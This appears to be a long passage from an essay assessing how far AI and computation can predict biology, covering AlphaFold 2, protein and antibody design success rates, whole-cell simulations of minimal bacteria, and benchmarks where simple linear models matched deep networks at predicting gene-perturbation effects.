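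Still, Yudkowsky has a point that a list of complications doesn't show that a problem is unsolvable, because a good method may not have to deal with each of them separately. Whether such a method will work for molecular machines depends on what made folding solvable.

### What AlphaFold 2 did

Google's DeepMind entered its AI system AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) contest. Competitors see only the protein sequences and, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, typically have three weeks to respond.

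The main score, which runs from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*). Percentages of 75, 90, 98 and 100, for example, give a score of about 91. Researchers usually treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, and Future Timeline (2020) reports that AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives 88 across 96 targets, presumably a mean lowered by a few poor predictions.

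On the hardest targets, which resembled no known structure, the best team's median score stayed at around 40 from 2006 to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold 2's median backbone error as 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

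AlphaFold 2 starts with the protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences from other species. These contain clues about which parts of the chain touch. For example, a positively charged amino acid at position 20 might sit against a negatively charged one at position 75. A mutation that reverses one charge will usually harm the protein unless another mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years the two positions therefore tend to change together, so a correlation between them suggests they are neighbours in the folded protein.

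The system keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of positions in the chain, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. If position 1 is close to position 2, and 2 is close to 3, then 1 can't be far from 3, so the network is built to update pairs in triangles. A second part of the network turns the tables into coordinates for the atoms. The result goes back through the network several times for refinement, and the system estimates how reliable each part of its answer is.

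DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with structures for about 100,000 different proteins, each of which had taken months or years of laboratory work. DeepMind then used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and trained again on the confident predictions and the measured structures together.

### Why both sides claim it

People who put their faith in reasoning see AlphaFold 2 as a case where a better method extracted an answer from existing data. Transformer gives the opposite reading, that the system learned structures from "generations of human biologists taking pictures of real proteins" rather than working them out from first principles. It adds that DeepMind had clean data in a standard format, a precisely defined answer and an established way to check it, a combination that no cancer archive offers.

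AlphaFold 2 depends on laboratory experiments for the protein structures it was trained on. Replacing the Protein Data Bank, which holds those structures, would cost roughly $20 billion at about $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold 2 also depends on evolution, because related sequences show which combinations of mutations organisms survived. Its accuracy drops sharply when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences.

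But the data alone don't explain the jump. The archive grew by less than half between 2016 and 2020, while the best score on the hardest targets more than doubled. Stronger evidence comes from OpenFold, a public reconstruction of AlphaFold 2. In 2024, Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues reported that a version trained on 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, was nearly as accurate as the version trained on the full set. Laboratories had measured that many chains long before 2020, although gene databases were much smaller then and computers were much less powerful. So for years, progress was held back largely by the lack of a better way to use the data.

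Deduction from physics has had less success. Jumper and colleagues list three obstacles: simulating molecules takes too much computation, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and accurate models of the forces are hard to build. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. All 12 folded into shapes close to the measured ones. So physical simulation can predict a protein's shape in easy cases, although its force formulas also contain constants fitted to experiments.

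AlphaFold 2 is a learned model with many parameters fitted to data, and it may predict well without giving a short explanation. A biologist can use it to predict a protein's final shape and still not know the order in which the parts folded. This hardly matters for prediction, but explaining how proteins misfold in disease would require more than the final shape.

### What remains hard in 2026

In Stanford HAI's *AI Has Sped Biological Discovery, Cracking Mystery Proteins*, Stanford bioengineer Russ Altman says that mathematicians consider a problem solved when the method works every time, whereas AlphaFold "works most of the time".

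Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, applied AlphaFold to nearly every human protein. Decades of laboratory work had produced structures covering 17% of the amino acids in those proteins, and AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. Many of the remaining stretches are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape to predict. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), disordered proteins make up 30 to 50% of the proteins in an organism, and the usual folding tools do not work on them.

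Proteins also move, and many do their job by switching between shapes. In 2022, Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins known to switch between two different folds. About 94% of its predictions matched one fold and missed the other. Newer systems such as Microsoft's BioEmu generate a range of shapes for each protein, but their training data includes far fewer measurements of movement than of fixed structures.

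The effects of small mutations are hard to predict for a related reason. The usual BRAF mutation in melanoma replaces one of the protein's 766 amino acids. The overall fold stays the same, but the protein remains switched on, so a nearly correct predicted structure could easily miss what makes the mutation dangerous. AlphaMissense, a 2023 model based on AlphaFold, does better by scoring how likely a mutation is to cause disease. It classified 89% of the 71 million possible single amino acid changes to human proteins as probably harmful or probably harmless. The score doesn't distinguish mutations that disable a protein from those that make it overactive, which would call for opposite treatments.

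Inferring what a protein does in the body from its structure is even harder. *Transformer* argues that researchers who knew every protein's shape perfectly would be little closer to knowing why proteins from a tumour help it spread.

### Frances Arnold gives up on rational design

Engineers want to predict the shapes of natural proteins. They also want to start with a job, such as speeding up a reaction, and find a protein that does it.

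In the 1980s, Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to alter subtilisin, an enzyme that breaks down other proteins, so that it would work in an organic solvent instead of water. She spent several years trying to reason out which amino acids to change. She then switched to directed evolution, and later described her earlier approach as somewhat arrogant.

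Directed evolution needs no theory of how the enzyme works. Arnold made random mutations in the gene, put the altered genes into bacteria, and tested thousands of the resulting enzymes in the solvent. She then took the best one and repeated the process. In 1993 she and Keqin Chen reported a version 256 times as active as the original in 60% solvent. It had ten mutations, and nobody could have explained beforehand why that combination would work.

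Going step by step helps because there are far fewer single changes to test than combinations. Subtilisin has 275 amino acids, each of which can change to any of 19 others. That gives 5,225 single changes, few enough to test a good share of them. There are about 3.5 × 10^30 ways to make ten changes at once. Arnold could reach a good combination without searching them all because some of the mutations helped individually. This fits Park and colleagues' later finding that single effects explain most of the variation within a protein. If the ten changes had helped only when made together, as under the parity rule, the method would have failed.

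Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. At that point, the history of enzyme engineering seemed to show clearly that experiment worked better than reasoning.

### Proteins from scratch

David Baker's group designed proteins with a program called Rosetta, which combined approximate physics with short fragments of known structures. In 2003 the group published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold nobody had seen in nature. Its measured structure matched the design to within 1.2 ångströms.

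Top7 came 17 years before AlphaFold 2, so researchers could design a new protein long before they could reliably predict the structures of natural ones. A designer can pick a simple, regular shape and then look for a sequence that strongly favours it, while someone predicting a natural protein's structure has to work with whatever evolution produced. Yudkowsky relied on this difference in 2008 when he expected chosen proteins to be easier than natural ones.

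Designing a protein to perform a function was harder. In 2008 Baker's group designed 59 enzymes for a reaction called the Kemp elimination, which no known natural enzyme had evolved to perform. Eight of them worked, but poorly, and the researchers needed directed evolution, Arnold's method, to improve one of them more than 200-fold.

Success rates are easiest to compare for binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. In 2022 Longxing Cao and others in Baker's group used Rosetta to design binders for about a dozen targets. They had to make and test 15,000 to 100,000 designs per target, and for most targets well under 1% worked.

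In 2023, Baker's group published RFdiffusion, a model trained to restore known protein structures after random noise had been added to them. To design a protein that binds a target, it starts with pure noise next to the target and removes the noise in steps until a plausible protein shape remains. A second network proposes sequences that should fold into that shape. AlphaFold 2 then predicts each sequence's structure, and the researchers discard sequences whose predicted structure doesn't match the design. Baker's group had already found that this check alone raised the success rate nearly tenfold. The check requires no laboratory work, so it is a measured example of better thinking reducing the number of experiments.

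BindCraft, which a group led by Bruno Correia and Sergey Ovchinnikov published in 2025, runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse, adjusting a sequence until the network predicts that the protein will bind its target. Antibodies took longer because they bind through flexible loops whose shapes are hard to predict. Earlier computational methods typically succeeded with fewer than one antibody design in a thousand. In 2025, the companies Chai Discovery and Nabla Bio reported much higher success rates with their systems, Chai-2 and JAM-2.

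| Year | System | What it designed | Share of tested designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Rosetta | Small binders | Well under 1% for most targets |
| 2023 | RFdiffusion | Small binders | 19% |
| 2025 | BindCraft | Small binders | 46% on average, 10 to 100% by target |
| 2025 | Chai-2 | Antibodies and antibody fragments | 16% |
| 2025 | JAM-2 | Full antibodies | 18% |
| 2025 | JAM-2 | Single-domain antibodies | 39% |

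The groups chose different targets and counted different strengths of binding as success, so small differences between rows mean little. Even so, the higher success rates greatly reduce laboratory work. For a 95% chance of finding at least one binder, a researcher needs to test about 3,000 designs at a success rate of one in a thousand, but only 15 at 19%.

That calculation assumes that designs succeed or fail independently, but the Chai-2 results show that they don't. The company tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. If each design had an independent 16% chance of binding and every target got the full 20, about 97% of the targets should have had at least one binder, but only half did. Some targets must be much harder for the system than others, and more designs from the same system would probably help less with those. JAM-2 later found binders for all 16 of its targets.

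A protein that binds may still be useless. *Learning from B Cell Evolution* (2025) notes that large antibody design campaigns produce many candidates with unreasonable structures or no practical prospects. Deciding which candidates to reject before testing was still a research topic in October 2026, when *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) appeared. Even a good binder that doesn't clump or provoke the immune system still has to go through trials in patients, like any other drug.

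Enzyme design has begun to catch up too. In 2025, researchers led by Sarel Fleishman at the Weizmann Institute returned to the Kemp elimination. Their best enzyme, made without directed evolution, was about a hundred times as efficient as earlier computer designs and differed from any natural protein by more than 140 amino acids.

### What the reversal supports

Arnold's early attempts to design proteins failed because nobody could calculate the effects of mutations well enough. An observer in the 1990s could reasonably have concluded that proteins were too complicated to design by thought, but the obstacle was the methods of the time, since proteins have not become any simpler. Decades of failure by capable people are some evidence that a problem in biology is hard, but little evidence of whether a better reasoner would also fail.

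The reversal gives less support to the boldest thesis, that existing data are enough. They are often enough to predict a protein's shape, so a biologist can now look up a prediction instead of spending a year in the laboratory. But they are seldom enough for design, because even the best systems fail so often that researchers must test the designs. The pattern fits the moderate thesis much better. Binder design used to take tens of thousands of tests per target and now takes dozens or fewer, close to the ratio of a thousand to ten that *Think Twice* had offered only as an illustration.

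*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* argues that AlphaFold's success shows less than it seems to, because AlphaFold learned to interpolate within the small, regular set of proteins that evolution left, and such a system is guaranteed to fail outside that set. The description of what AlphaFold learned is largely right, and it explains why the hardness proofs were no obstacle. The claim of guaranteed failure is too strong, because AlphaFold 2 often predicts designed proteins correctly even though they have no evolutionary relatives, and design groups depend on this. What it learned evidently extends some way beyond natural proteins, although designers also favour simple shapes that are easy to predict.

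How far the lesson extends to the rest of biology depends on how similar the other problems are to this one. Protein researchers had an input that nearly determines the output, a huge archive in one format, and a binding test that takes days. New molecular machines of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind have no such archive, except where their parts are proteins. Researchers predicting a drug's effect on a tumour have a patchy archive and a test that takes months, and nobody knows whether the available measurements determine that effect.

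## Predicting what a whole cell will do

Someone who knew the shape of every protein in a cell would still not know how the cell would respond to a drug that blocks one of them. Researchers have tried to predict such responses in two ways. Some build mechanistic models, made of parts and causal steps that a person can follow. Others train models on measurements of cells and accept predictions without a short explanation. Researchers have got furthest with mechanistic models in some of the simplest bacteria known, and have mostly used learned models on human cells grown in dishes.

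### Twenty-eight models of one bacterium

*Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite of the human urinary and genital tract, has only 525 genes. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (2012), Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues simulated its whole life cycle, accounting for every gene whose function was known. They drew on more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the program's code fills nearly 3,000 pages.

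No single kind of mathematics suited the whole cell, so Karr and colleagues divided its work into 28 processes and modelled each one separately. They treated the breakdown of RNA as a series of random events, for example, but calculated metabolism from the balance of chemicals entering and leaving each reaction. Sixteen sets of variables, such as the number of copies of each molecule and the shape of the cell, connect the models. For each simulated second, the program shares out the cell's supplies, runs the 28 models independently and combines the results:

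state one second later = state now + change from process 1 + … + change from process 28.

Suppose the cell has 1,000 units of fuel, making protein would use 900, and copying DNA would use 300. If the program shares the fuel in proportion to demand, the two processes get 750 and 250, and both slow down. This method works only if the processes hardly affect each other within a single second, which Karr and colleagues assumed.

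The time simulated cells took to start copying their DNA varied by about 64%, but the length of the whole cell cycle varied by only 9%. Nobody had programmed this consistency into the model. Cells that started late had had longer to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so they copied it faster. Karr and colleagues suggested that real cells keep their timing steady in the same way.

### Where the simulation went wrong

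Karr and colleagues also deleted each gene in turn from the simulated cell. They classed 284 genes as essential and 117 as non-essential, which agreed with earlier laboratory results 79% of the time. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* lists 382 of the 525 genes as essential, so calling every gene essential would be right about 73% of the time. The model's 79% is only a small improvement on that, though the two percentages may not cover exactly the same genes. The model still captured a real pattern, since such close agreement would arise by chance less than once in ten million tries.

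Some of the model's errors led to discoveries. The model predicted that cells without the gene *lpdA* would die, but in the laboratory they survived and grew slowly. Karr and colleagues searched the genome for a gene that could do the same job and found *nox*, which has a similar sequence. They calculated that the *nox* enzyme would need only about 5% of its capacity to explain the observed growth. In two other cases, they inferred from the growth of mutant bacteria that they had assumed the wrong speed for an enzyme. The corrected speeds were close to those already measured in related species. A person could trace each of these errors to a particular part of the model.

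Other problems came from the published data. One measurement of the DNA in a cell was less than a third of what the chromosome must weigh. Much of the other data came from different organisms, because *M. genitalium* is hard to study. The processes in the model also accounted for only about half of the energy that cells produce.

The simulation was also slow. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that simulating one division took ten hours on a cluster of 128 processors, about as long as the bacterium takes to divide.

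### Designing the smallest genome

Biologists can also test what they know about a cell by trying to design one. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute set out to make a bacterium with only the genes it needs. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which has 901 genes and grows faster than *M. genitalium*.

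Biologists had earlier compared the first two sequenced bacterial genomes, found about 256 genes in common, and proposed those as the minimum for life. But two species can do the same essential job with unrelated genes, so a list of shared genes will leave some jobs out. For their first design, Hutchison and colleagues combined the biochemical literature with data from about 16,000 random insertions of DNA, each of which could break a gene. If cells survived with a gene broken, the gene looked unnecessary. The group removed 440 such genes, divided the design into eight segments, and tested each segment in a cell whose other seven genome segments were normal. Only one segment produced living cells, and they grew poorly.

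In Science News' *Scientists build minimum-genome bacterium* (2016), Craig Venter, the institute's founder, says that "every one of our designs failed". They failed partly because some genes back each other up. Daniel Gibson, another member of the group, compared these genes to the engines of a twin-engine jet, which can keep flying if it loses either engine but not if it loses both. Breaking one gene at a time can't reveal this. If 432 genes each look unnecessary, there are 93,096 pairs that might not be safe to remove together.

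Hutchison and colleagues had also overlooked genes that a cell can survive without but needs to grow well. To find them, they made about 30,000 new insertions and let the cells multiply for more than 40 generations. Cells with damage to these genes were present at the start, but faster-growing cells had crowded them out by the end. The researchers classified 229 of the 901 genes as this type. After three more rounds of designing, building and testing, they had a living cell, JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes, including 149 whose function they did not know.

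Existing knowledge was therefore not enough to design even a very simple cell. But there are about 10^271 ways to choose which of 901 genes to keep, and the group took four rounds to find one that worked. The insertion experiments had shown which genes the cell needed, but not why. That knowledge gave the researchers considerable control over a cell they could only partly explain.

### Simulating the minimal cell

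The institute later added some genes back so that the cell would divide normally. The new version, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes, and according to JCVI, researchers reduced the number with unknown functions to 92. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* describes a model of the cell's chemistry in which 98% of the enzyme reactions are supported by experiments or by what is known about the genes. The model's predictions of which genes the cell needs had a correlation of 0.59 with laboratory results, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also identifies 30 essential genes whose functions remained unclear.

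Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the complete cell cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a genetically minimal cell, in three dimensions, from DNA replication to division. The simulation includes random events, so no two simulated cells are the same, and it predicts how much their daughter cells will differ. It follows molecules rather than individual atoms. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that the simulated cycles were, on average, within two minutes of the real cell's 105-minute cycle.

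The match is remarkable, but it was not quite a prediction made in advance, because Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grew and repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments. The simulation also reproduced several other measurements, including how long RNA molecules last and how many ribosomes a cell contains. A harder test would be to predict how the cell would grow on a new food, or after losing several genes, before anyone ran the experiment.

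Simulating each cell cycle took up to six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times as long as the real cell needs. ScienceBlog reports that simulating 50 cells took about 15,000 processor-hours in total. More computing power would help, but it would not reveal the unknown gene functions. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and much more complex regulation, so modelling one in the same way would require a vast number of further measurements.

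### What a learned model does

A learned model can predict a cell's behavior without a list of the cell's parts. It usually trains on experiments in which researchers perturb one gene in each of many cells, by switching it off or turning it up, and then count the RNA copies that each cell makes from thousands of other genes. The model receives a description of normal cells and the name of the perturbed gene, and must predict the new RNA levels.

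The easiest version of the task combines two perturbations that each appear separately in the model's training data. A harder one involves a gene that nobody has perturbed, so the model needs information about which perturbed genes are similar to it. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* describes a neural network that gets this information from a database of gene functions. If its training data include the effect of switching off one ribosome gene, the network can estimate the effect of switching off another. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on general data before they learn a particular task, look for such similarities in measurements of millions of unperturbed cells. The hardest version involves a type of cell for which the model has no perturbation data.

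### Deep networks against simple formulas

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. In the first test, they used data from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the networks on the data for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested how well they predicted the effects of the other half. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

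For comparison, they used a formula that simply adds the effects of the two genes:

level after both = level after A + level after B − normal level.

If a gene's RNA is normally at 5 on a logarithmic scale, rises to 6 when A is turned up and to 7 when B is turned up, the formula predicts 8 when both are turned up. The formula can't represent interactions between genes and uses no data on pairs. To score a prediction, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues squared the error for each of the 1,000 most active genes, added up the squares and took the square root. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the formula.

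None of the networks found interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects, more reliably than a rule that always predicts normal levels. The data contained about 5,000 interactions among 124,000 possibilities. The rule gets some right because the combined effect is smaller than the sum in most interactions, so predicting no effect errs in the right direction. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

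For genes that the networks had never seen perturbed, the comparison was a linear model. Ten numbers describe each measured gene *g*, ten more describe each perturbation *p*, and a table of weights *W* combines them:

level of *g* after *p* = average level of *g* + Σ *G*(*g*, *i*) × *W*(*i*, *j*) × *P*(*p*, *j*),

with the sum running over all pairs of *i* and *j* from 1 to 10. None of the networks consistently beat this model, or even the average level of each gene across the perturbations in the training data.

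The best method was the same linear model, except that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took the ten numbers for each perturbation from experiments on a different cell line. Those data helped more than what the foundation models had learned from millions of unperturbed cells. A likely reason is that unperturbed cells mainly show correlations between genes rather than causation.

The test used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but other studies have found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report that a simple method developed at the drug company Pfizer beat the leading deep networks. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established networks on ten datasets. Averages perform well because many perturbations change cells in similar ways, for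 instance by putting them under stress.

Some newer networks reportedly do better. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a network that learns from many kinds of perturbation experiment at once, and reports that it predicts more accurately than GEARS and several methods built on foundation models. This result is consistent with the finding that data on perturbed cells are especially valuable.

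### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started an annual contest called the Virtual Cell Challenge. For the first contest, the institute's researchers switched off 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells. Competitors got the results for 150 of the genes to train their models on and could check their progress on another 50. The final ranking depended on the remaining 100.

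The contest used three measures, because a prediction can be good in one respect and bad in another.

| Measure | What it tests | How a poor model can do well |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | How far the predicted levels are from the real ones, averaged over all genes | Predict small changes, since most genes hardly respond |
| Differential expression score | What share of the genes that really changed the model identifies | Name genes that respond to almost any perturbation |
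| Perturbation discrimination score | Whether a prediction is closer to the real result for its own perturbation than to the results for others | Get the directions right and exaggerate the sizes |

An example with two genes shows the last weakness. Suppose that perturbation A really changes their levels by +1 and −1, and perturbation B changes them by +1 and +1. A model predicts changes of +100 and −100 for A. Its errors add up to 198 when compared with the real result for A and 200 when compared with the result for B, so the model gets a perfect score for telling them apart. The overall score also counted anything worse than a simple baseline as zero, so a competitor could give up on the mean absolute error and lose nothing more, however large the error became.

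Competitors found that they could raise their scores by transforming their predictions without making them more accurate. The organisers added a separate prize based on a wider range of measures. A model's rank in such a contest is therefore weak evidence of how useful it would be for choosing a drug target. Someone looking for a target may care about only a few genes, while someone checking a drug's safety needs to know about rare but large effects.

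Work from 2026 has not settled whether deep networks have an advantage. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out", noting that many comparisons found no benefit over linear methods, while several recent ones used measures on which foundation models did better. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* examined a different task, using the responses of some groups of cells to predict how another group would respond to a stimulus. On four datasets, a method without a neural network matched or outperformed deep models.

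### Laws too diffuse to state

These results are disappointing for the many people who think machines could master cells without anyone finding a theory of them. Such machines would exploit complex patterns that Noah Smith calls "cloud laws". In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, he describes human science as a search for patterns that people can compress into a formula and share, and argues that useful patterns, perhaps including some in biology, need not all be that simple.

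Smith also gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. He says that nobody there knows exactly how the mirrors are made, because the method consists of countless small tricks known to different employees. This supports the claim that people can control a process without a short theory of it. However, Zeiss's employees learned their tricks by making many mirrors and checking the results.

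Adam Green made a more detailed case for biology in a 2022 essay published by Markov Bio. He criticises what he calls the "mechanistic mind", the assumption that researchers must build models people can understand in order to control living things. In his view, biologists have described ever smaller parts in the hope that cures would follow, but understanding the parts has not enabled them to predict the whole. He notes that Francis Collins, a leader of the Human Genome Project, predicted in 2001 that within 20 years doctors would routinely match cancer treatment to the genetics of each tumour. Green cites an estimate that only about 7% of American cancer patients benefit from drugs chosen that way.

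Green would treat medicine as a search problem. A patient is in one state, the doctor wants another, and the task is to find an action that leads from the first to the second. The doctor needs a function

*f*(current state, action) = next state,

and it doesn't matter whether anyone can explain how the function works. Green expects large neural networks trained on messy data of every kind to learn it best in the long run, because general methods with enough data and computing power eventually beat hand-built ones in chess and language. He also thought specialised models would do better at first, so the success of linear formulas in 2025 does not refute him.

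Some of his analogies are weaker than others, though. Chess programs can easily play themselves millions of times, and text is plentiful. He called self-driving cars the most instructive case, because the contest was still going on, and expected Waymo's approach of detailed maps and hand-chosen categories to lose. By 2025 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week, although it had also come to rely more on learned models.

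The colorectal cancer case counts against the broadest version of Green's criticism, because researchers used a short and incomplete causal explanation involving EGFR to work out which drugs to combine.

### New cells, new drugs and control

Suppose someone had trained a model on melanoma cells in 2010 and asked it how colorectal cancer cells would respond to vemurafenib. If the model had transferred the melanoma response, it would have wrongly predicted success. To predict correctly, it would have needed to learn about EGFR from other data. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues transferred data between two cell lines, predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both. Transfer therefore works less well where cells differ, and those differences are often what a doctor most needs to know.

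*PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* describes a model that can predict how cells will respond to a drug absent from its training data. Such a model can use a drug's chemical structure much as GEARS uses a gene's known function. This should work best when the new drug resembles familiar ones, though even a small change to a drug can sometimes alter which proteins it blocks. A drug with an unfamiliar structure may act on a protein that no drug in the training data affects.

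A model can help with control without being very accurate. Suppose that 1,000 drugs differ in their true benefit with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of zero, and a model's predictions have random errors of the same size. The top-ranked drug will have a predicted benefit of about 4.6 and a true benefit that averages about 2.3. That is half the predicted benefit, but still much better than a drug picked at random. If the errors are three times as large, the top drug's predicted benefit will be about 10 and its true benefit about 1. A search over many drugs tends to select those whose benefit the model overestimates, so the more drugs it covers, the more important it is to test the ones it ranks highest.

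Doctors can also check a patient's response and correct the treatment as they go, as Green's version of the problem allows. This is practical for blood sugar, which a sensor can measure every few minutes, but much less practical for a tumour that doctors biopsy once or twice.

Whether a learned model counts as reasoning through a complex system depends on how well it predicts in unfamiliar conditions. The additive formula predicts the effects of many pairs of perturbations well, but few people would say that it reasons about cells. If a network could reliably predict the effects of interventions unlike any in its training data, it would be odd to deny that it had captured how the cell works just because nobody could interpret its weights. A scientist's intuition is also hard to put into words, and people judge it by its results. The networks tested in 2025 mostly fell short of that standard,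 because they had trouble even with combinations of familiar perturbations.

People would still learn less from a model's mistakes if they couldn't read the model. When Karr's simulation was wrong about *lpdA*, the error pointed to a missing enzyme. A similar error in a large network might come from any of millions of weights, and researchers usually respond by collecting more data and retraining it.

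### Measurement as the shortage

Niko McCarty would love to see a virtual cell but thinks nobody can create one by computation alone, because biologists haven't yet measured enough. They can't yet answer even simple questions without an experiment, such as whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a particular plant gene.

McCarty describes ways to follow a cell over time without killing it, such as drawing out a tiny amount of its fluid to read its RNA, or engineering it to export RNA in protective particles. Some molecules are missing from old data, so neither a person nor a machine could learn their effects from it. For example, biologists discovered only recently that some RNA carries sugars, because the standard methods for studying RNA had been filtering those molecules out.

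McCarty is not entirely opposed to the learned approach. He accepts that new measurements might go into models that do the work for people "without understanding per se". Green concedes that data from experiments on humans are scarce and that nobody can learn human biology efficiently from random measurements. He compares training a model on mice to learning to drive in a different vehicle on different roads, and concludes that the quality of such stand-ins for people limits how fast medicine can improve. The two disagree about whether scientists need to understand cells, but both expect progress to depend on better experiments.

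The benchmark results support McCarty on one point, since data from perturbed cells improved predictions more than a far larger collection of ordinary measurements did. They also suggest that methods are part of the problem. A linear model made better predictions than the networks from the same training data, so the networks cannot have been close to the best predictions that data allowed. Protein prediction methods before AlphaFold 2 also fell well short of what their data allowed.

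Measurement can't replace prediction entirely, however cheap it becomes. Human protein-coding genes form about 200 million possible pairs, and the 124 pairs in the leukaemia data are less than a millionth of them. Testing each pair in 100 cells would take 20 billion cells, for one cell type under one set of conditions.
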